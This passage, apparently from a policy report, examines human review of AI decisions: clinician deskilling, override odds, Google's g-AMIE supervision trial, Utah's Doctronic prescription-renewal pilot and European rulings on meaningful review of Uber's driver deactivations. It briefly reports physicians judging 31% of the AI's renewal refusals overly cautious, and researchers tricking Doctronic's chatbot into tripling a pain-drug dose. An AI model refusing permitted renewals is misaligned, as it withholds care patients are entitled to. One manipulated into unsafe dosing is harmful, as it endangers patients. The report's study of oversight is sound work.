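*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI software. The table gives the share of the 5,013 examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

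| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

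The timing of the tests may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on, and this could become a habit.

Even a temporary loss would matter for oversight, because doctors who check an AI normally work with it every day, as the Polish doctors did. If they search less carefully, they will find fewer of the polyps that the software misses. A hospital could keep scheduling some examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate.

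### When the system is better than its reviewer

Reviewers face a harder problem when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of 50 physicians, about half of them residents. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians.

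Stronger models have helped doctors more without closing this gap. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 experienced American generalists questions based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The doctors wrote management plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. AI improved the doctors' plans, but these still scored below the plans of many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had offered. Adding these would have made the plans better than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's, so the doctors were contributing something of their own.

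A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, compared giving doctors the AI's opinion first with giving it second. Both arrangements improved the doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Some simple arithmetic shows when an expert's overrides add errors. Suppose a diagnosis is yes or no, an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 30 of every 100 cases. The AI will be right in 22.5 of these and the doctor in 7.5. A doctor who overrules the AI at every disagreement therefore adds three errors for each one they fix. In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the human's, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are

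a(1 − h) : h(1 − a).

| Doctor's accuracy | Odds for an AI that is 90% accurate | Odds for an AI that is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 85% | 1.6 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.5 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

Expertise makes overrides less harmful, and a doctor who is more accurate than the system should usually prevail. But even a doctor who is right 95% of the time should usually defer to a more accurate AI. Shared weaknesses make the doctor less likely to be right when the two disagree. If the doctor in the first example is also wrong in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, because both misread the same faint shadow, the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement rise from 3 to 1 to 4 to 1.

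The weaker party can still be justified in overriding if it has strong enough further evidence. For the doctor in the first example, that evidence must reverse odds of 3 to 1. A sign found on examination would be enough if it was not in the AI's input and was more than three times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Against the 98% system, the sign would have to be more than 16 times as likely.

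### Information the system lacks

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that emergency doctors use information an algorithm lacks. These doctors decide whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut, and can use a risk score calculated from nine facts about the patient. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members were identical on all nine facts. No algorithm that used only those facts could tell the patients in a group apart. The doctors' decisions still partly predicted which of them would have a bad outcome, so the doctors must have been using other information.

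Most of these groups contained only a handful of patients, so the researchers also developed a looser definition. They call a group of patients indistinguishable if, for every algorithm *f* in some chosen class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group. Here *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small tolerance. Put simply, none of the algorithms can do much to sort the group's high-risk patients from its low-risk ones. If the doctors' judgments do track outcomes within the group, the doctors are adding something.

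Alur and colleagues used simple decision trees as the class of algorithms and reduced more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles to seven groups. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where it helps and rely on the score in the others. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applies an earlier test to the same medical problem and argues for keeping experts involved even when an algorithm easily outperforms them.

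A modern AI that reads clinical notes and scans would have access to much of what this risk score leaves out. The doctor's remaining advantage would be knowing what nobody has recorded. For example, the patient may look much sicker than the blood tests suggest, may have stopped taking a drug last week, or may not want surgery. The record may also contain another patient's results.

In most of the trials with language models, physicians lacked the advantage of seeing the patient. The physicians in Goh's trial read written cases, and those in Wu's had only the information in the medical record. A doctor at the bedside might therefore compare better with an AI than these trials suggest. But a remote reviewer who sees only what the AI saw has to rely on better judgment alone, which they may not have.

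Reviewers also need a way to notice what an AI has left out. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' medical advice were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A doctor who checks each recommendation could correctly approve all of them and still miss an omission. Doctors would spot a missing test more easily if they wrote down their own plan before reading the AI's.

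*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a stricter separation, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, mainly because people seldom changed their minds when a correct AI disagreed with them. People who saw the advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so this advantage mattered less. A hospital that uses AI to rule out a dangerous disease might still prefer to show doctors the advice, because an undetected error can kill a patient.

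## Which clinicians supervise AI consultations and prescriptions

Some AI systems question patients directly about symptoms, propose a diagnosis or renew a prescription, and the clinician who supervises them may never meet the patient. An organisation can have a specialist, a general physician, a nurse practitioner or a pharmacist supervise the AI, or let it handle routine cases alone. Google has tested a system in which a physician approves every case. Utah is letting a company reduce physician review as its AI builds a track record, while Illinois has reserved therapeutic decisions for licensed professionals.

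### How g-AMIE divides a consultation

AMIE is Google's experimental AI for medical conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), which may question patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A consultation has four steps:

1. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text, lists possible diagnoses and asks more questions to tell them apart.
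2. Another AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice.
3. g-AMIE writes a note with the symptoms, findings, likely diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A primary care physician reads the note and transcript, makes edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do the last step hours later, but general practitioners who supervised Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, had to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

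Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat many conditions, often under a physician's supervision. Both human groups had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving advice. The supervisors were 20 other primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. They did not know whether a person or the AI had done the interview.

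| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | | 20, with a median of 4.5 years' experience | 10 of each, with medians of 8 and 6 years |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Message accepted by the supervisor, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

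The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, although physicians usually supervise them. They had more years of experience, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest they were more used to this kind of restricted interview. The physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and plans, but independent raters did not find these more complete.

This comparison is about who should conduct the interview. Every supervisor was a primary care physician, so it does not show whether a nurse practitioner could supervise g-AMIE.

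### What the supervising physicians added

The researchers had independent physicians rate the notes before and after editing. The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The edits improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the other group.

Some of the apparent damage may reflect raters' preferences. Supervisors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater might mark the shorter note down. Supervisors also made useful changes that a diagnosis score could miss, such as adding urgent referrals. g-AMIE once overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged gallbladder inflammation less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that supervisors consistently corrected false details in the notes.

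Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review about 17 cases in the time ten consultations take. The saving is uncertain because it comes from comparing two studies. The supervisors also found the work mentally demanding, and if a hospital responded to the saving by doubling their patients, the review could become a formality.

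### What patient actors cannot show

An actor follows a script with a known correct answer and can report examination findings on request, whereas a real patient may forget a drug, hide how much they drink or have two illnesses at once. The supervisors were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, but a mistake could not hurt anyone. Some supervisors said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient.

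Sixty scenarios are also too few to reveal rare disasters. If an AI made a fatal mistake in one consultation in 100, a set of 60 consultations would have a 55% chance of containing none. A short study also cannot show whether automation bias sets in after months of mostly good notes.

The trial probably also understates how well the human interviewers can perform, because they had no special training for text consultations and could not examine anyone. The results therefore support trying g-AMIE's workflow with real patients, but they do not show that it would be safer than an ordinary appointment.

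### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone further and let an AI make decisions for real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test a product, and in January 2026 it let Doctronic, a health technology company, begin using AI to renew prescriptions.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. Doctronic left out all injectables. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot change a dose, start a new drug or renew controlled substances. The programme still covers drugs with serious risks, such as apixaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause them.

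A patient pays $4, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI looks up the latest prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases of review:

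- For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic applies the 250-renewal threshold to each drug class, according to Medical Economics (2026). The contract lists drugs from at least nine classes, so physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals before release. This change is sensible because an AI that handles cholesterol drugs well may still handle antidepressants badly.

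Pharmacists provide another check throughout. Each renewal carries a label showing that it came from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. But the pharmacist has to notice a problem first, and may not know what the patient told the AI.

### What the early results can support

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious.

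The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first objected to, so the rate could only go up. If two physicians each objected to a random 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99% of them. The remaining 3%, where neither physician was satisfied with what the AI had gathered, is the more useful figure.

Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews. A physician who approved everything without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time, so a high agreement rate could reflect either an excellent AI or nominal review. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should help, especially if it includes planted errors.

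The Doctronic contract provides for benchmarks but sets no passing score. A later Utah agreement with a company called Legion is stricter, though it covers only psychiatric renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would fall short of the 98% threshold using either the 91% or the 97% figure.

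Even a perfect score on 250 cases would be weak evidence about rare errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will contain none. Checking 2,250 lowers that chance to about 11%, but if the mistake affects only one class of drug, physicians still see just 250 relevant cases. In the last phase, a reviewer who samples 10% of renewals will miss nine in ten errors, and will find the others after the patient may have taken the drug.

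Temporary review is also reliable only if the system stays the same afterwards. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. That may be an improvement, but the physicians' reviews would then apply to the old version. Utah should require another period of full review after any change that makes the AI more likely to approve renewals.

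The pilot has grown slowly. Seven months after launch, physicians were still checking renewals before release. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September. That share is far below the 72% in the earlier report, but the two figures may count different things, since some patients probably dropped out or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

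### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The contract makes Doctronic responsible for running the system and lets an injured patient seek any ordinary legal remedy. Under the contract, the state licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another clinician.

This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it means a patient can learn little from the name on the prescription about who made the decision. It also weakens the deterrent that a licence normally provides.

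Draft legislation that Utah published on 24 November 2026 would put more of the liability on companies. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that if an AI acts before a clinician reviews its decision, anyone who controls the system could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would. A patient could recover the full amount from any of them, including the developer. No agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability.

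The draft would also presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care, if nothing about the system could reasonably have revealed the error. Clinicians who disagree with an AI may face more legal risk. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 49% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A supervisor who fears a lawsuit might therefore accept AI advice they doubt.

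### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme. They had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. They argued that without contact with a physician, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians have also warned against AI prescribing, and the consumer group Public Citizen backed the board.

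Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a pain medication dose. Axios notes that the Utah service has separate safeguards. In its review, the state found that these safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal and said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It reminded the board members that their role was advisory and invited them to examine the data. Doctronic said it remained focused on expanding access to routine care safely. The state later set up a joint working group with the board.

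The state's main argument was sound for the first phase, but it does not support the later ones, because the purpose of the pilot is to stop reviewing every renewal. The board's complaint about physician contact also has a weakness. In its proposal, Doctronic argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. An AI that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than a busy doctor who clicks "renew", though it may know less about the patient's history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's electronic health record. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state has since named better access to records as one of its improvements to the pilot and removed one drug from the pilot's list.

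The qualifications of those overseeing the programme were also disputed. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing it. The specialists may understand how the software fails, but they need clinicians to judge which failures are dangerous. The state's slides list an advisory group that includes physicians, a pharmacist and a physician assistant.

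### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the AI could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review. This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots.

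A first prescription is harder to supervise than a renewal. When an AI renews a drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. An AI that writes a first prescription for acne has to make the diagnosis as well as choose the drug. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that it can diagnose correctly, and a dermatologist may be a better reviewer than a general physician if the rash could be something other than acne.

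Utah's draft law would treat most of the planned reduction in review as a move to autonomy. "Meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the ability to change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, does not count. Doctronic would therefore have meaningful review only in its first phase, and could enter the later phases only under a special agreement with the state. The draft also excludes review by clinicians with too many cases, too little time or too little information, so a hospital could not meet the requirement by hiring one physician to approve thousands of g-AMIE notes.

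### Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 through the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which aims to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but the AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50, interact directly with clients. A g-AMIE-style interview by an AI therapist would therefore probably be illegal, even if a psychologist read every transcript.

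There is a reasonable safety argument for treating therapy and prescribing differently. A therapist's conversation with a client is itself the treatment, so a supervisor who reads it the next day cannot take back a harmful reply to someone who is suicidal. A physician can stop a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

But a licence requirement does not help someone who cannot find or afford a therapist. That person may turn to a general chatbot that isn't advertised as therapy and that no clinician supervises. The Act also allows community and faith-based support, so lawmakers accepted that unlicensed people can provide some kinds of help.

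Utah has made nearly the opposite choice in a related field. Its agreement with Legion lets an AI renew antidepressants, which the state justifies by saying that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. The AI cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Both states could be right, because renewing a stable patient's prescription is a much narrower task than therapy.

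### Weighing safety, access and professional interest

Reviewing every case makes most sense when the AI proposes a new diagnosis or treatment, because an error could misdirect the patient's care for months. But the workload grows with the number of patients, and g-AMIE's supervisors did not clearly improve its diagnoses. A clinic could have supervisors look for missed emergencies and check what facts they can, rather than rewrite good notes.

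Temporary review could save far more clinician time. If checking a renewal takes three minutes, reviewing all of 100,000 renewals takes 5,000 hours, while reviewing them at Utah's final sampling rate takes 250 to 500. The saving matters because nearly all of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. But the pilot has not yet delivered much of the benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, in its update about three months after launch, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Patients without internet access may gain nothing, and many discover that they have run out of refills only when they reach the pharmacy, as a pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026).

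Supporters of temporary review compare it to how medicine trains clinicians. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, argues that nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained acceptance through supervised practice and that AI should do the same. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a new nurse practitioner who misunderstands a drug harms only their own patients, while one AI can repeat the mistake with every patient it treats who takes that drug. An AI therefore needs a longer record of supervised practice than a person does, and continued testing afterward.

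Professional interest affects all sides of this debate. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes supporters of the Illinois law saying it would protect the jobs of behavioural health providers. Doctors also have an interest in keeping control of prescriptions, and Doctronic has an interest in not having to pay doctors. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make the doctors' safety concerns wrong.

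Utah could also test whether physicians are the right reviewers. Pharmacists know drug interactions well, and according to Doctronic's proposal, the state has already expanded prescribing authority to them and to nurse practitioners. The independent evaluators could give the same renewals, some with planted errors, to physicians, nurse practitioners and pharmacists. Physicians might be better at noticing that a patient needs a different treatment, while pharmacists might catch more unsafe drug combinations for less money.

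## What courts and regulators require of a human reviewer

Utah's draft law would define "meaningful review" for health care. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied a broader test since 2018, covering loans, jobs, benefits and many other decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents.

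If a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. A company therefore has a strong reason to claim that someone reviewed the case, and courts have to decide whether the review was real.

### The drivers' case against Uber

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour. For example, repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time might indicate "cancellation fraud" (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

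The Next Web (2020) reported that when the drivers sued, Uber said it had deactivated them only after manual reviews by a specialist team. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings.

Uber had two reviewers and a written duty to look beyond the software, which on paper looks better than much of the review in insurance or content moderation. The first court accepted Uber's account. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding (Turner, 2023), ruling that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

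The judges objected mainly to a lack of evidence. Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and its messages to most of the drivers did not mention any specific conduct. The risk team worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that the team had contacted three of the four drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

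The court also noted that Uber had not made clear the "qualifications and level of knowledge" of its employee reviewers, according to a translated passage quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. It concluded that there was insufficient evidence of actual human intervention.

The court treated the staff's knowledge as evidence of whether they could have made a real decision, and only Uber could supply that evidence. It did not find that the staff were unqualified or name a qualification they should have had.

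The fourth driver's case supports this reading. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court accepted the interview as sufficient evidence of human intervention. In BDK Advokati's account, the court did so without separate proof of the interviewer's qualifications.

An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks. A driver who cancelled six rides might explain that the car had broken down or that a passenger had threatened them. But the interviewer may have already decided, so an interview is better evidence that a person took part in the decision than that they judged well.

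### Evidence that might have satisfied the court

The court did not give companies a list of documents to produce. Its objections suggest that Uber would have had a much stronger case with the following:

- a description of the reviewers' training and what they knew about fraud, the software and drivers' work
- notes on each case showing which facts they considered beyond the software's alert
- a record of the driver's explanation and how the reviewers assessed it
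- figures for how often the reviewers rejected an alert and restored an account

The figures on rejected alerts would probably have been the most persuasive. If the team had restored 60 of 400 blocked accounts, it would have been hard to call its work symbolic. Restoring none could have meant either that the software was very accurate or that the reviewers approved everything, and the court would have needed the case notes to tell which.

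In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April judgment, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automating two kinds of driver suspension. Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating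 driver suspensions*.

The temporary blocks show that the timing of review matters as well as its quality. A driver blocked for two weeks loses two weeks' income, even if a good reviewer then restores the account. An employer that hires qualified reviewers only for the final decision may still automate earlier decisions that have serious effects.

### Four legal standards compared

The Uber court used a test from GDPR guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under this test, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's AI Act, the UK's data protection rules and California's privacy rules express similar ideas in different words.

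| | GDPR guidelines | EU AI Act | UK Act and guidance | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To oversee the system, including by overriding it | To go against the recommendation | To make or change the decision |
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Competence and training; understands the system's abilities and limits | Competence to go against the recommendation | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
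| Information | All relevant data | Must be able to interpret the output correctly | Available input data and additional factors | The output and any other relevant information |
| Required credential | None | None | None | None |
| Date of application | May 2018 | December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses | February 2026 for the Act | January 2027 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. High-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions about hiring or dismissing workers.

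These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR still applies in the meantime. It also covers programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, which the AI Act leaves out. In Europe, a system like Cigna's, which matched claims against a list, might therefore fall outside the AI Act but still be subject to the GDPR test.

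In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The UK data protection regulator is more specific in its AI guidance. It expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors, rather than routinely apply the recommendation.

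California's rules on automated decision technology define the reviewer most precisely. A business falls outside them only if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

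Of the four, only California centres its definition of a reviewer on knowledge of the system. It doesn't expressly require the reviewer to know much about lending or medicine, although a reviewer would struggle to analyse a loan application properly without knowing something about loans. The GDPR guidelines leave the meaning of "competence" open, so a company must decide how much of each kind of knowledge the job needs.

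### The effect of failing the test

Under the EU's GDPR, a decision that receives only nominal human review counts as solely automated, which makes it unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the company tells people about them and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

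In California, a business without a suitable reviewer must meet extra duties, including giving notice and, in many cases, letting people opt out. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having a reviewer does not exempt a system from its rules. Companies therefore have less reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role under the Act than they do in California.

A qualified reviewer at the end of the process may not help if the important decision was made earlier. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. Biber describes the 2023 opinion of the adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who argued that a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The court took the same view that December.

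A loan officer may have formal authority to approve applications and long experience of lending, but if the bank almost always follows the applicant's score, that experience rarely affects the decision. To make the officer's review substantive, the bank would have to give them evidence besides the score and accept that they will sometimes approve applicants with poor scores.

### Two reviewers for biometric identification

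The AI Act has a stricter staffing rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14 bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

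The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. Even separate checks involve a trade-off. In the face recognition study described earlier, untrained volunteers rejected 79% of false matches in the hardest group and 33% of true matches. If two such people judged independently and both had to confirm a match, they would block about 96% of the false matches but also about 55% of the true ones.

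Those volunteers saw unusually hard pairs, and trained staff should do better. The arithmetic still shows why the law needs to specify reviewers' competence as well as their number. The second reviewer would also catch fewer errors than calculated, because the same resemblance can fool both people. Two reviewers make most sense where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest and missing a true match does less harm.

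Uber also had two reviewers, but that did not persuade the court. A second reviewer adds little if both have the same limited information and the same incentive to agree.

### Protection for reviewers who disagree

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive, which deals directly with companies like Uber, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

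The directive uses the same words as the AI Act, "competence, training and authority". Unlike the other standards, it also protects the people who oversee automated systems from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. A risk analyst who restores many accounts would have some legal protection against a manager who wants fewer reversals.

This protection could be more useful than a credential. A licence may give a reviewer the confidence to object, but it does not stop an employer from reducing their hours or giving the work to someone else. The protection still depends on the reviewer proving why the employer treated them badly, which is difficult if the contract simply ends.

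Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, gives further examples of authority that exists only on paper. In one, a manager sees that software has flagged the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the record. The draft also reports that the Polish employment advisers who seldom overrode their algorithm were trained by someone who had helped design the system. The trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

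The manager and the advisers could already see that some results were wrong, so more expertise would not have helped them. The manager needed a button and someone to explain it, and the advisers needed assurance that they would not get into trouble for making a reasonable correction.

### What the laws leave to employers

These standards mostly describe what a reviewer must be able to do, rather than which certificate they must hold. The EU's Digital Services Act requires "appropriately qualified" staff for complaints but does not define the phrase. Several American insurance laws, however, require a licensed clinician. A general law could hardly list credentials for every decision, because some decisions, such as judging suspected cancellation fraud, have no recognised qualification.

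An open standard lets an employer choose someone who understands the decision under review. For Uber, a former driver with training in fraud detection might have been a better reviewer than a lawyer or data scientist. A credential requirement could exclude that driver while admitting someone with an irrelevant degree.

The disadvantage of this standard is that neither the company nor the people affected can easily tell in advance whether a reviewer meets it. A regulator can check a medical licence in a few minutes, but Uber's drivers had to wait until 2023 for the appeal court to decide that reviews from 2018 to 2020 had not been meaningful.

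The Dutch draft turns "competence" into questions employers can ask. Could the reviewer make the decision without the algorithm? Do they know which data it uses, how often it is wrong and how its output would change if the inputs changed? The draft also recommends that reviewers have a basic knowledge of statistics and that organisations teach them the social skills a decision may require.

These questions may be too demanding for one person. According to the draft, evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the original decision, and a medical specialist may be unable to master both medicine and the software. The draft suggests a "team in the loop", in which subject experts work with colleagues who know the system. A hospital could have a doctor assess each patient and an analyst check the AI's errors across thousands of patients.

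Sharing review among a team should not let everyone avoid responsibility. If the doctor assumes the analyst has checked the software, and the analyst assumes the doctor will notice bad advice, both can miss an error. The employer needs to decide which of them can suspend the system and what evidence would justify doing so.

According to the draft, reviewers should consider information the algorithm cannot handle well. A person may recognise that a payment looks suspiciously large because of a misplaced comma, or that an applicant's address is missing because it is protected. Asking people for more information takes time and can intrude on their privacy, so reviewers need to learn when further questions are worthwhile.

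Training reviewers is sometimes a legal requirement. Under an Austrian ruling, an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not uncritically adopt an algorithm's results. The AI Act similarly calls for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. But the trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone is weak protection.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guidance in July 2025. According to its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. Only the first of these is mainly about the reviewer. Review by a very capable person could still fail if the screen hides the relevant facts or the daily target leaves too little time to read them.

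### Green's objection to human oversight

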